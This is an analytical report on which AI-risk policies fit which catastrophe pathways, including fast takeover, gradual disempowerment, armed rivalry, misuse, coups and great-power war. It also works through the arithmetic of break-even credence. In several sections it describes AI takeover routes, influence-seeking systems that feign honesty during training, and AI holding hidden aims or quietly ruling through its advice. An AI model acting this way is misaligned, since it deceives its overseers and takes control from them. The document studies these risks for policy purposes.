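# Matching AI risk interventions to threat models

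## The question and the terms it needs

Many people think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which kind. A law that would prevent one catastrophe may do nothing about another, or make it more likely. A government that wants to lower the risk has to choose among restrictions on computing power, pauses in development, state-funded programmes to build advanced AI and many smaller measures, without knowing which danger is real.

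Suppose Anna and Ben both write to their member of parliament about "AI existential risk", the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Anna expects an AI system to improve so quickly, perhaps within weeks, that it can seize control before anyone reacts. She wants a law that stops companies from building such a system. Ben instead expects firms, voters and officials to hand one task after another to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, until nobody with power depends on ordinary people for work, taxes or consent. Anna's law might delay this but would not prevent it, because useful, obedient AI systems could cause it. Ben wants rules on which decisions people must keep making, and on how people live once their labour has lost its value. Either of them could get the law they want and still suffer the catastrophe the other fears.

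*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, places Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among the writers who describe a rapid seizure of control, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh among those who describe a slow loss of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) traces the slow version back to Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which included a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. It also cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse, so a slow pathway can still end suddenly.

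The two fears call for different laws partly because the thing to forbid is different in each. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides AI disasters into a hazard, the events that follow from it and the final harm. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, which displaces human workers until they cannot afford what they need to survive. Most people want such AI for its many good uses, so it is hard to act at that stage. Most of the effort must then come later, in shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. In Anna's case, the hazard is a system that hardly anyone would want if they knew what it would do, so a ban at the source makes more sense.

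### Basic terms

A *threat model* is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, covering who or what acts, by what steps, how fast and with what warning. The phrase comes from computer security, and many AI documents still use it in a similar sense. In a passage on cyberattacks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes threat models as ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI. The wider sense is necessary here because Ben's catastrophe has no attacker. A *pathway* is the course of events that a threat model describes. An *intervention* is a deliberate action, such as a law, treaty, spending programme or technical measure, meant to make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful.

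*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental work, though definitions differ on how wide. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define it as AI that can do "most cognitive work" as well as humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A treaty that took effect "at AGI" could start years earlier under the first definition. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at any cognitive work.

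*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system uses its abilities in line with human intentions and values. The word also refers to research toward this goal. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For Anna, alignment is nearly the whole problem, because a superintelligence that shared human aims would have no reason to seize control from people who wanted to keep it. For Ben, it is a smaller part of the problem, because an AI system can do exactly what its owner intends and still put the owner's employees out of work.

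*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days, weeks or a few months, and a slow one years or decades. The speed matters for safety because developers can observe a system's failures and repair them in the next version only if the system has not already become too powerful to correct. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, lists how quickly decisive capability could emerge as a point of dispute. Sceptics of a fast takeoff argue that progress so far has been gradual and confined to particular domains, that people will build advanced AI through many guided iterations, and that a self-improving system would run into physical and infrastructural obstacles. These arguments count against Anna's fear but hardly affect Ben's. Yet in one of the chains of reasoning,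 gradual progress is taken to show that AI existential catastrophe is not credible, which follows only if every such catastrophe has to be sudden.

*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Some authors also count the software and data centres. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so a rule that binds only a few large developers does not restrict people who have already downloaded the model.

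### The exchange of December 2023

The question of which intervention fits which threat model came up by accident on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. On 11 December 2023 a pseudonymous writer, bhauth, published *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a post about the strength of bone, wood and diamond. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution builds bodies out of weakly joined parts and that intelligent engineering could do far better. bhauth answered in part that living cells cannot simply make diamond instead of bone, because growing diamond takes highly reactive intermediate chemicals that form only under extreme conditions, and microscopic systems cannot contain those conditions.

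A reader asked how relevant nanotechnology was to AI risk, and whether stories about it persuaded people to take the risk seriously. The first answer was that the case for worry does not depend on nanotechnology. A dangerous AI would not openly turn on people until it expected to win, which would at least require keeping its own hardware running without them. Today that hardware depends on a globalised economy, but a society full of household and industrial robots might give a hidden AI another way to do that, if it could hack them all at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described losses of control that involve neither biology nor nanotechnology. On this view, Yudkowsky's version added speed. A superintelligence that could grow its own infrastructure might strike sooner and with less warning, and this mattered for "what regulations to ask for".

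The next reply appears to be by a commenter called faul_sname, whom the following commenter compliments on it. It attributed much of the confusion to people speaking of "the AI x-risk thesis" as if there were only one. faul_sname thought very few people deny that more capable AI brings new dangers with some real chance of human extinction. The trouble starts when somebody wants a plan more specific than a ban on general-purpose computing, because the measures that would help against Yudkowsky's sudden takeover and those that would help against Christiano's slow slide into irrelevance are, in faul_sname's words, "almost entirely disjoint". That is probably too strong, though it holds up better for more drastic measures. The comment listed no measures to support the claim, and better knowledge of what AI systems can do would help both Anna and Ben.

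This led to a two-part rule. A cheap action is worth taking even if it helps with only one threat model. Before taking an action that destroys a lot of value and might help a little with only one threat model, people should find out whether that threat model is realistic. A *cheap action* is an intervention whose total downside, including lost benefits and added risks, is small compared with what is at stake. A *value-destroying action* gives up large benefits or freedoms, or adds large risks, whether or not the threat it targets is real. The rule sets no threshold for how likely a threat model must be to count as "realistic". That threshold has to be calculated and depends on the action's total downside.

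In the same comment, faul_sname objected that the sudden version seemed to assume an AI could produce something as good as modern chips without giant supply chains or long and expensive experiments. This, faul_sname said, was exactly what people wanted evidence for. The argument about diamond and bone therefore has some bearing on policy. If there is no shortcut through biology or nanotechnology, an AI needs human industry for longer, and the case for an expensive measure aimed only at a sudden takeover is weaker.

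### Scenarios and demands

The next commenter sorted the possibilities by how quickly an AI becomes more capable and how soon it can do without people. This gave three scenarios, called "foom", "thump" and "whimper". Another reply matched each to a political demand, and a later one added "splat". These labels are slang, so the rest of this report uses the plain names in the table.

| Label in the thread | Plain name | Course of events | Political demand |
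|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | Fast takeover | An AI becomes extremely capable very fast and soon needs no human help | A pause in AI development |
| Thump | Armed AI rivalry | An AI improves at a moderate pace and gains partial independence, for example through a nation that its help makes unconquerable | A government-funded crash programme to develop AI |
| Whimper | Gradual disempowerment | AI slowly makes people irrelevant, until they can no longer turn it off | An overhaul of drug and device regulation, so that people can enhance themselves |
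| Splat | A possible outcome of armed AI rivalry | A war between coalitions destroys supply chains, and equally complex ones cannot form again | None given |

The commenter gave brief reasons for the demands. A fast takeover, once under way, moves too quickly for anyone to control, so the only useful time to act is before it starts. Even then, the commenter saw only modest value in a pause, which would extend people's lives by the length of the pause but might not prevent their deaths in the takeover. In an armed rivalry, a dictator whose forces now have rifles and pickup trucks might acquire swarms of hypersonic drones, and the other side would need equivalent weapons in greater numbers. The commenter argued that free countries have far more resources and can therefore use AI models that are less efficient but easier to control.

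A country cannot meet both demands, because a crash programme speeds up the development that a pause is meant to stop. Choosing the wrong threat model could therefore increase the danger as well as waste money.

The oddest demand concerned gradual disempowerment. It was to reform the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, so that people could have neural implants or other enhancements. The argument was that people would not have to remain the most intelligent beings, but would need enough intelligence to check their AI assistants' work and avoid being cheated out of their property and power. This addresses fraud, which is one way of losing influence, but does little for workers whose employers replace them with cheaper machines. The pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* begins with that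 kind of replacement, so someone could take gradual disempowerment entirely seriously and still see medical regulation as a side issue.

The commenter who proposed the three scenarios thought armed AI rivalry was the most likely and imagined something like a cold war, with people and a rogue AI on one side and people with AI under their control on the other. The commenter, who admitted to having no expertise in international politics, proposed that nations sign treaties early to ally against any nation proven to be working with a rogue AI. The "splat" scenario starts from a similar standoff. One coalition of people and AI comes to believe that nobody can defeat it, another coalition disagrees, and the war between them wrecks the supply chains that complex industry depends on. Such a war could happen without AI, but an AI that flattered a vain dictator could make it much more likely.

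A fast takeover is over before a legislature can respond, whereas slower scenarios give people a chance to see what is happening and change the rules along the way. Legislatures therefore have to pass laws against a fast takeover before anyone has seen one, and it is hard to win votes for a law against something that has never happened and sounds like science fiction. Someone who thinks a fast takeover is very likely has reason to be pessimistic about governance as a whole.

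Another participant objected that a slow scenario does not guarantee this chance, since an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could talk people out of using it. The person who made the remark agreed, and added that misuse of AI on a scale that disrupted governments, for instance with a biological weapon, could have the same effect. Bostrom, whose comment on the whimper Kulveit and colleagues quote, goes further and says that the process may take a long time but that choices made near the start may decide whether the outcome is inevitable. People in a slow scenario would therefore have time to notice the problem, but may lose the power to act before they do.

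The thread also contains a rough calculation of how complete a pause would have to be. One commenter reasoned that a takeover within 90 days implies that the AI's resources double in less than a week. At one doubling a week, 90 days allows almost 13 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 7,400. If ten equally strong power blocs could build such an AI and nine restricted it, the remaining bloc would start with a tenth of the world's resources. It would need log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 extra doublings to make up the difference, which the commenter rounded up to four. Restrictions across nine tenths of the world would thus delay the takeover by about four weeks. The commenter did not think such growth possible from current technology, since shipping parts alone takes days, and expected that an AI would first have to work through many slow intermediate stages.

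## The main pathways to an AI catastrophe and what would stop each

The LessWrong thread described three scenarios and mentioned misuse only in passing. Two more pathways need separate treatment because the AI in them may obey people throughout. A small group could use obedient AI to take over a state, and great powers could go to war because AI has made their rivals' weapons more threatening. The table compares all six pathways. The speeds are rough estimates based on how each pathway works, since few writers on these pathways give timings.

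| Pathway | Who acts | How fast | Warning | Step an intervention must block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | An AI system that its developers cannot control | Hours to months | Little or none | Building the system before anyone knows how to make it safe |
| Armed AI rivalry | A hostile state or group, perhaps with an uncontrolled AI | Months or years | A military build-up, parts of which are easy to hide | The hostile side's gaining a decisive military lead |
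| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, officials and consumers, without a common plan | Years or decades | Many signs, but people dispute what they mean | Institutions' ceasing to need people |
| Misuse | An individual or small group | Days to months, once the attacker has the means | Little about the attacker, more about what AI models can do | Getting the dangerous ability, or turning it into mass harm |
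| Seizure of power | A few people with obedient AI | Months or years of preparation, then hours or days | Changes in who commands AI systems, though the plot is secret | One person's or group's sole command of AI that replaces soldiers and officials |
| Great-power war | Governments, perhaps all acting in self-defence | Years of build-up, then hours or days | A visible crisis with unclear intentions | The advantage of striking first |

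### Fast takeover

A fast takeover starts with an AI system that is good at improving AI. Yudkowsky compares this to investing in bonds. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, but if the investor uses it to buy more bonds, wealth grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms reinvests its ability in the same way. The process could still fizzle out if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Yudkowsky expects it either to fizzle out quickly or to run away within weeks or hours, because steady progress that people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

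In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. He expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on methods as primitive as the sigmoid, a mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades until researchers found and popularised a simple alternative that worked better. Researchers would have no later chance to replace those methods, though he thinks they might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Blocking this pathway therefore means preventing the first critical attempt while the methods remain immature.

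Yudkowsky compares losing a conflict with such a system to a day when everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts, a research group, objects that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. But an AI could wait until it no longer needed people to keep its hardware running, as someone pointed out in the LessWrong thread. Although the objection doesn't rule out a fast takeover, it suggests also blocking the AI from becoming physically independent of people.

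### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A machine can learn by trial and error which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to reach, so institutions increasingly pursue substitutes for what people care about. Police want less crime, for instance, but they measure complaints and the public's sense of security, and a powerful system can improve both by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

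At first, people notice problems with the measures and adjust them. Later this task becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they give it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano presents this as a consequence of failing at *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. On his account, technical research could prevent much of the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that such research is not enough, because people could lose their influence even if every system did what its designers intended.

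Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms then compete to sell them what they want. If AI did the work, households would lose their main income and firms would have less reason to supply them. Governments could also come to need their citizens less. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens than states that tax wages, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by taxes on AI profits.

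"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In the milder one, people keep or even increase their wealth but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Redistribution would help with poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. A successful intervention must either keep institutions dependent on people or give people some other leverage over those institutions.

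A gradual catastrophe can still be quick by political standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who sees a 50 per cent chance that people will cede control to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. Critch places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On that timetable, a government that spent ten years debating the rules would finish too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. A long stall would therefore weaken them too, unless existing AI were already good enough to replace most workers.

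### Armed AI rivalry and great-power war

Armed AI rivalry and great-power war can both end in fighting between states. The danger in an armed rivalry is that a hostile side gets ahead, whereas a great-power war can start while the two sides are evenly matched, because each fears what the other might do.

It is also hard for one country to stay out of military competition. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of those weapons put American forces at a disadvantage. Officials can feel forced to use a weapon even when they know it is prone to accidents.

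*AI Neorealism*, a short essay on ways AI could end civilisation, describes how such a rivalry might become a war. It assumes that new technology makes attack easier than defence, and that military AI systems cannot make promises the other side can trust. The second assumption rests on *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. An AI commander cannot guarantee a ceasefire if it must obey a later order to resume fighting. Each side might then do best by attacking early, and retaliation could escalate until nobody recovers. Human generals cannot bind their governments either, though, so this problem already exists and corrigible AI would merely fail to solve it.

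According to the table, an intervention must stop the hostile side from gaining a decisive lead. Other countries could do this by denying it the means or by keeping up with it. A government-funded crash programme is meant to help them keep up, but keeping up can also give the hostile side more reason to strike first.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the connection with war through nuclear deterrence. Deterrence requires each country to have a *second-strike capability*, meaning enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Better sensors and data processing might let a country track submarines, missiles and command systems that used to be safe. A government that feared losing its weapons would then be under pressure to use them first in a crisis, even if it didn't want war, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

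Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railways of 1914. Many historians think that interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, and so helped start and widen the First World War, although others dispute this. The trains ran as intended. AI that finds submarines would also be working as intended, so making AI more reliable would not prevent this kind of war. Governments would have to protect their retaliatory forces or agree not to threaten each other's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is.

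### Misuse and seizure of power

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The AI may work exactly as designed. The worry is that one determined person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. The paper includes states and corporations among the possible culprits. A narrower category of individuals and small groups is more useful for choosing policy, because governments can threaten or negotiate with another state but often can't do either with a person they don't know about.

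They reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover, and call a disaster "catastrophic" when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and spreads across a wide area. By this standard, an engineered pandemic could be one of the worst events in history without being existential. Kaj Sotala (2018) notes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, using the example of biological weapons, that how dangerous an AI is also depends on the world's defences. Governments can therefore try to keep attackers from gaining the ability to make such weapons, or make it harder to kill many people with them.

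Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes a different use of obedient AI, in which a small group seizes power. Its members may already hold high office or run an AI company. Rules that keep powerful AI away from outsiders would not stop them, because they have lawful access.

In the past, anyone who seized a state needed thousands of others to cooperate. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while someone overthrows it. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. To prevent such a seizure, no person or small group should be able to command those systems alone. Some warning should be possible, since contracts, chains of command and access rules leave records, although a plotter would try to hide them.

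Better alignment could make a coup easier if "alignment" means that AI obeys whoever gives the orders. An AI that refused illegal orders would be less useful to a plotter, but a head of state might control the courts or rewrite the law first so that the orders count as legal.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies existential risks by how the catastrophe comes about. *Decisive* risk is the possibility that superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event leading to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The catastrophe has a single source, which becomes more powerful as it reaches into every part of society. *Accumulative* risk is the build-up of smaller harms that ends in an irreversible collapse. Many AI systems damage different parts of society, and each kind of damage makes the others worse.

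Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed public trust, and criminals can hijack insecure household devices. None of these problems would be existential alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and because people no longer believe what they are told, they riot or ignore attempts to restore order. Governments absorbed in their own crises cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

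Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Most countries recovered from the pandemic, however, so it is better evidence that crises can spread than that their damage is irreversible. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of the argument, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential, and this would still justify a good deal of prevention.

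Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh wants to combine the two approaches. Monitoring alone would not block anything, so the sector bodies would also need the power to limit the use of AI in their sectors.

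How suddenly a risk strikes matters less to whether central control suits it than Kasirzadeh's division between decisive and accumulative risks suggests. Kasirzadeh uses nuclear nonproliferation as the model for controlling decisive risk, yet compares accumulative risk to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition raises the danger a little. Central control helps with nuclear weapons because few countries can make the necessary material, however slowly or quickly the danger grows. For AI, its suitability similarly depends on whether a pathway requires something that only a few actors have, such as the largest computing clusters. A fast takeover might require such a resource, but replacing office workers with ordinary AI products probably does not.

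Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as one class. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, whereas under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it can keep running smoothly without needing people. Stronger power grids and better cyber-defences would help against accumulative risk but do little against gradual disempowerment, where they would mostly make an AI-run economy more robust.

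### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify risks by whose behaviour would have to change to reduce them. In an accident, a developer or engineer could have been more careful or competent. In misuse, someone wants to do harm, so policy can try to change that person's motives or restrict their access. A risk is *structural* when changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce it, because the situation would push anyone else in the same position towards the same choice.

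Research that makes AI easier to understand and less likely to fail can reduce accidents. Limiting publication and access, and punishing offenders, can reduce misuse. Reducing structural risks requires rules that bind many actors at once. Those actors must agree on the problem and on what behaviour is unacceptable, and they need ways to detect and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes establish such rules.

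Great-power war, armed rivalry and gradual disempowerment are mostly structural. Seizure of power fits under misuse, and a fast takeover looks like an accident, since a developer builds something that behaves in an unintended way. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples shows why the accident label can mislead. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

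A fast takeover could be called an accident whether AI companies skipped safety tests to keep up with each other or didn't know which tests to run. In the first case, persuading one company to be careful might only give the lead to a less careful one, so a rule would have to cover all of them. In the second, even a rule that every company obeyed would not be enough without more research.

### Two hard cases

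Suppose a general uses AI to overthrow a government, but the AI has aims of its own. The general and everyone else believe the coup succeeded, and it would be difficult to tell from outside whether the general or the AI was governing. Sotala describes a similar situation in a company whose AI officially only gives advice. Because the advice has never been wrong, nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it, so the AI is in control in practice.

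A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since AI systems capable of taking over a country would have handed it to the person who gave the order. But the commenter also thought a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control.

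This case belongs in two rows of the table, but nobody has to choose between them before acting. The general's plan and the AI's both require AI forces that one person commands and nobody independent can inspect or stop, so preventing that arrangement would block both. Alignment research could remove the AI's private aims, but it could also give the general more reliable troops. If a dictator already commands such forces, it is too late to block this step from inside the country, though other states might appeal to the dictator's own interest in not being overthrown by their AI forces.

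Christiano describes the other hard case in the second half of *What failure looks like*. Training tries out very many ways for an AI to behave and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would score well, because pleasing its supervisors is a good way to gain it. Such systems would at first be useful and look harmless. Rewarding whichever systems seemed honest would not solve the problem, because it would make seeming honest the best way to gain influence. Christiano admits not knowing how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

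Society comes to rely on these systems, perhaps over decades, until it could not recover if many of them failed together. The systems then have less reason to cooperate, and people could lose control of them within days. During a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, a few systems stop behaving as intended, and others follow as the disruption spreads. Control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders issuing an order that nobody carries out.

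This scenario requires many AI systems to turn against people or fail at about the same time. Systems working for rival companies and armies might keep each other in check, unless most of them were copies of a few models and shared the same faults. The *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, also asks why people would not require human decision-makers in the military and other strategic infrastructure. Requiring them would make a violent takeover harder, but farming, hospitals and transport would still depend on AI.

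Governments may not agree to expensive measures against this threat until they have seen a clear warning. Christiano expects occasional early disasters that could serve as one, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if companies are good at correcting small failures, medium-sized ones may never happen, and the next failure anyone sees could be the final catastrophe.

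An intervention has to work during the slow part of this pathway, before people lose the ability to run essential services without AI. Christiano warns that keeping that ability could be very expensive. Someone who called the pathway a fast takeover might overlook the years in which laws could limit society's dependence on AI, and conclude that only stopping AI development could help. Correcting each problem as it appeared, which someone might count on if they called the pathway gradual disempowerment, would fail in the last few days.

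### Many routes to catastrophe

Together, these pathways and mixtures of them form what Sotala calls a *disjunctive* argument, in which any one of them would be enough for a catastrophe. Sotala was answering critics who correctly said that the usual story of an escaped superintelligence depends on many details all being true. An AI would not need superhuman ability in every field, for example, if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberattacks or manipulating people. It would not have to escape either, since its owners might release it for profit, out of misplaced confidence or for ideological reasons.

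An AI might also attack early, despite poor odds of winning, if it expected a stronger rival to act first and waiting would make its odds worse. Sotala's scenarios therefore include failed takeovers that still kill ten million people or more.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which the DeepMind review summarises, has the opposite structure. It breaks the argument for an AI takeover into six claims, all of which must be true, and estimates the probability of each given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised this by a couple of percentage points to allow for scenarios that break the assumptions. The reviewers add that splitting an argument into many claims may bias the result downwards, because people rarely assign a claim a probability close to 100 per cent.

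Breaking one link stops a chain that needs every link to hold, but if several separate chains lead to catastrophe, the others remain. For independent pathways with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Six pathways with a hypothetical probability of 5 per cent each give a total risk of about 26 per cent, and closing one of them completely lowers it to about 23 per cent.

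Now suppose that one pathway has a probability of 20 per cent and the other five have 1 per cent each. The total is about 24 per cent, nearly the same as before, but closing the likeliest pathway would reduce it to about 5 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on the overall risk of an AI catastrophe and have very different reasons to support a particular law. Real pathways also share causes, such as competition between developers, so treating them as independent can give the wrong total. An intervention that removed a shared cause could make several pathways less likely.

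The disjunctive argument is a good reply to someone who thinks that refuting one scenario removes the danger. But listing more pathways does not show how likely each one is or which one a government should block.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked Sotala whether any measures would be worth a tenth of the available safety resources if there were a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous AI would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe but not to take over the world. Sotala assumed that there were some but found it "hard to know what exactly they might be". Sotala suggested that regulation might help if many companies started to let early general AI run their daily business, but even that idea applied only to a particular scenario and would depend on details that Sotala did not know. Another reader pointed out that work against pandemics or nuclear war could also reduce the danger from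 AI, since an AI with harmful goals might use pathogens or nuclear weapons.

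## How likely a threat model must be to justify the cost of acting on it

The rule from the LessWrong thread was to freely take actions that sacrifice little, and to check that a threat model is realistic before destroying a lot of value. Simple arithmetic can show how likely a threat model must be to justify a given action.

### The break-even credence

Let q be someone's credence (degree of belief, stated as a probability) that a threat model is real, and let r be the chance of catastrophe if it is. An intervention would lower that chance by d percentage points, but would take away a share c of the value of the future that people have if they survive. Set the value of that future at 1 and of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that if the threat model is false, the intervention prevents nothing but still takes away the same share.

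If nobody acts, the chance of catastrophe is qr, so the expected value of the future is 1 − qr. If people act, the chance falls to q(r − d), but a future without a catastrophe is worth only 1 − c. The expected value is then (1 − c)(1 − q(r − d)). The *break-even credence*, written q∗, is the credence at which acting and not acting are equally good:

1 − q∗r = (1 − c)(1 − q∗(r − d))

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain q∗ gives:

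q∗ = c / (d + c(r − d))

When the cost is small, this is close to c/d. The denominator has a small extra term because nobody bears the cost in a future that ends in catastrophe anyway.

If a threat model has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an action would halve that chance, then r is 20 per cent and d is 10 percentage points.

| Cost of the action (c) | Break-even credence (q∗) |
|---|---|
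| 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1% | about 10% |
| 5% | about 48% |
| 10% | about 91% |

The action isn't worth taking if it costs more than about 11 per cent, even if the threat is certainly real. People with credences of 2 per cent and 60 per cent should both support the action that costs 0.1 per cent, but they would disagree about the one that costs 5 per cent. Neither could resolve that disagreement by pointing out how bad the catastrophe would be, because the formula already counts it as the loss of everything.

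The result depends just as much on how well the action works. If it lowered the risk by one percentage point instead of ten, a cost of 1 per cent would be justified only at a credence of about 84 per cent or higher. A law may therefore not be worth its cost even if its advocates are right about the threat.

The length of the sacrifice also affects c, because c is a share of the whole future. If everyone's quality of life falls by 1 per cent permanently, c is 1 per cent. If the fall lasts only five years, c is about 0.125 per cent for someone who looks forty years ahead, and far less for someone who also counts later generations.

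### What counts as a cost

Money is the easiest cost to measure, but an intervention can have other downsides. Suppose a licensing law for AI developers would halve the 20 per cent risk above, and administering it would cost 0.01 per cent of the future's value. Counting only money, the law would be justified at a credence in the threat model of about 0.1 per cent.

Governments have faced this problem in other fields. The White House budget office (OMB, 2003) asked the public how to evaluate homeland security rules, which take up people's time and reduce convenience, privacy and economic productivity, as well as requiring direct spending. An airport search, for example, requires little spending but takes up a lot of passengers' time.

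Lost benefits can be much larger than administrative costs. If the licensing law also delayed new medicines and cheaper goods, and that delay reduced the future's value by 0.5 per cent, the break-even credence would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The value people would lose by giving up advanced AI altogether is harder to estimate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work raises growth to 30 per cent, but may kill everyone at the start. The highest risk of extinction the planner would accept equals c for a permanent ban on such AI. If the planner is indifferent between the safe future and a gamble with a 0.28 per cent chance of extinction, the safe future must be worth 0.28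 per cent less than the abundant one.

The planner accepts a 0.28 per cent chance of extinction in the case that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, with future welfare discounted at 3 per cent a year. The figure depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. That case assumes that welfare cannot rise above a ceiling, however much people consume. If each doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of welfare, the planner accepts a 45 per cent chance.

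The lower figure also depends on how close people's welfare already is to its ceiling. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living, which would mean that someone in a rich country could have a tolerable life on about a dollar a year. If present consumption were 100 times that level, the same equations would give about 6 per cent. For a ban that eliminated a 20 per cent risk, the break-even credence would be 1.4 per cent on the original assumptions and about 31 per cent with this one change. With no ceiling on welfare, the ban would never be worth it. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban if they differ on how much additional wealth improves welfare.

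Restricting AI could mean giving up longer lives as well as economic growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls an earlier model in which people would accept fairly large existential risks from AI if it also made them live longer. Society would lose much less from a temporary pause than from a permanent ban, and Nick Bostrom has modelled how long a pause should last.

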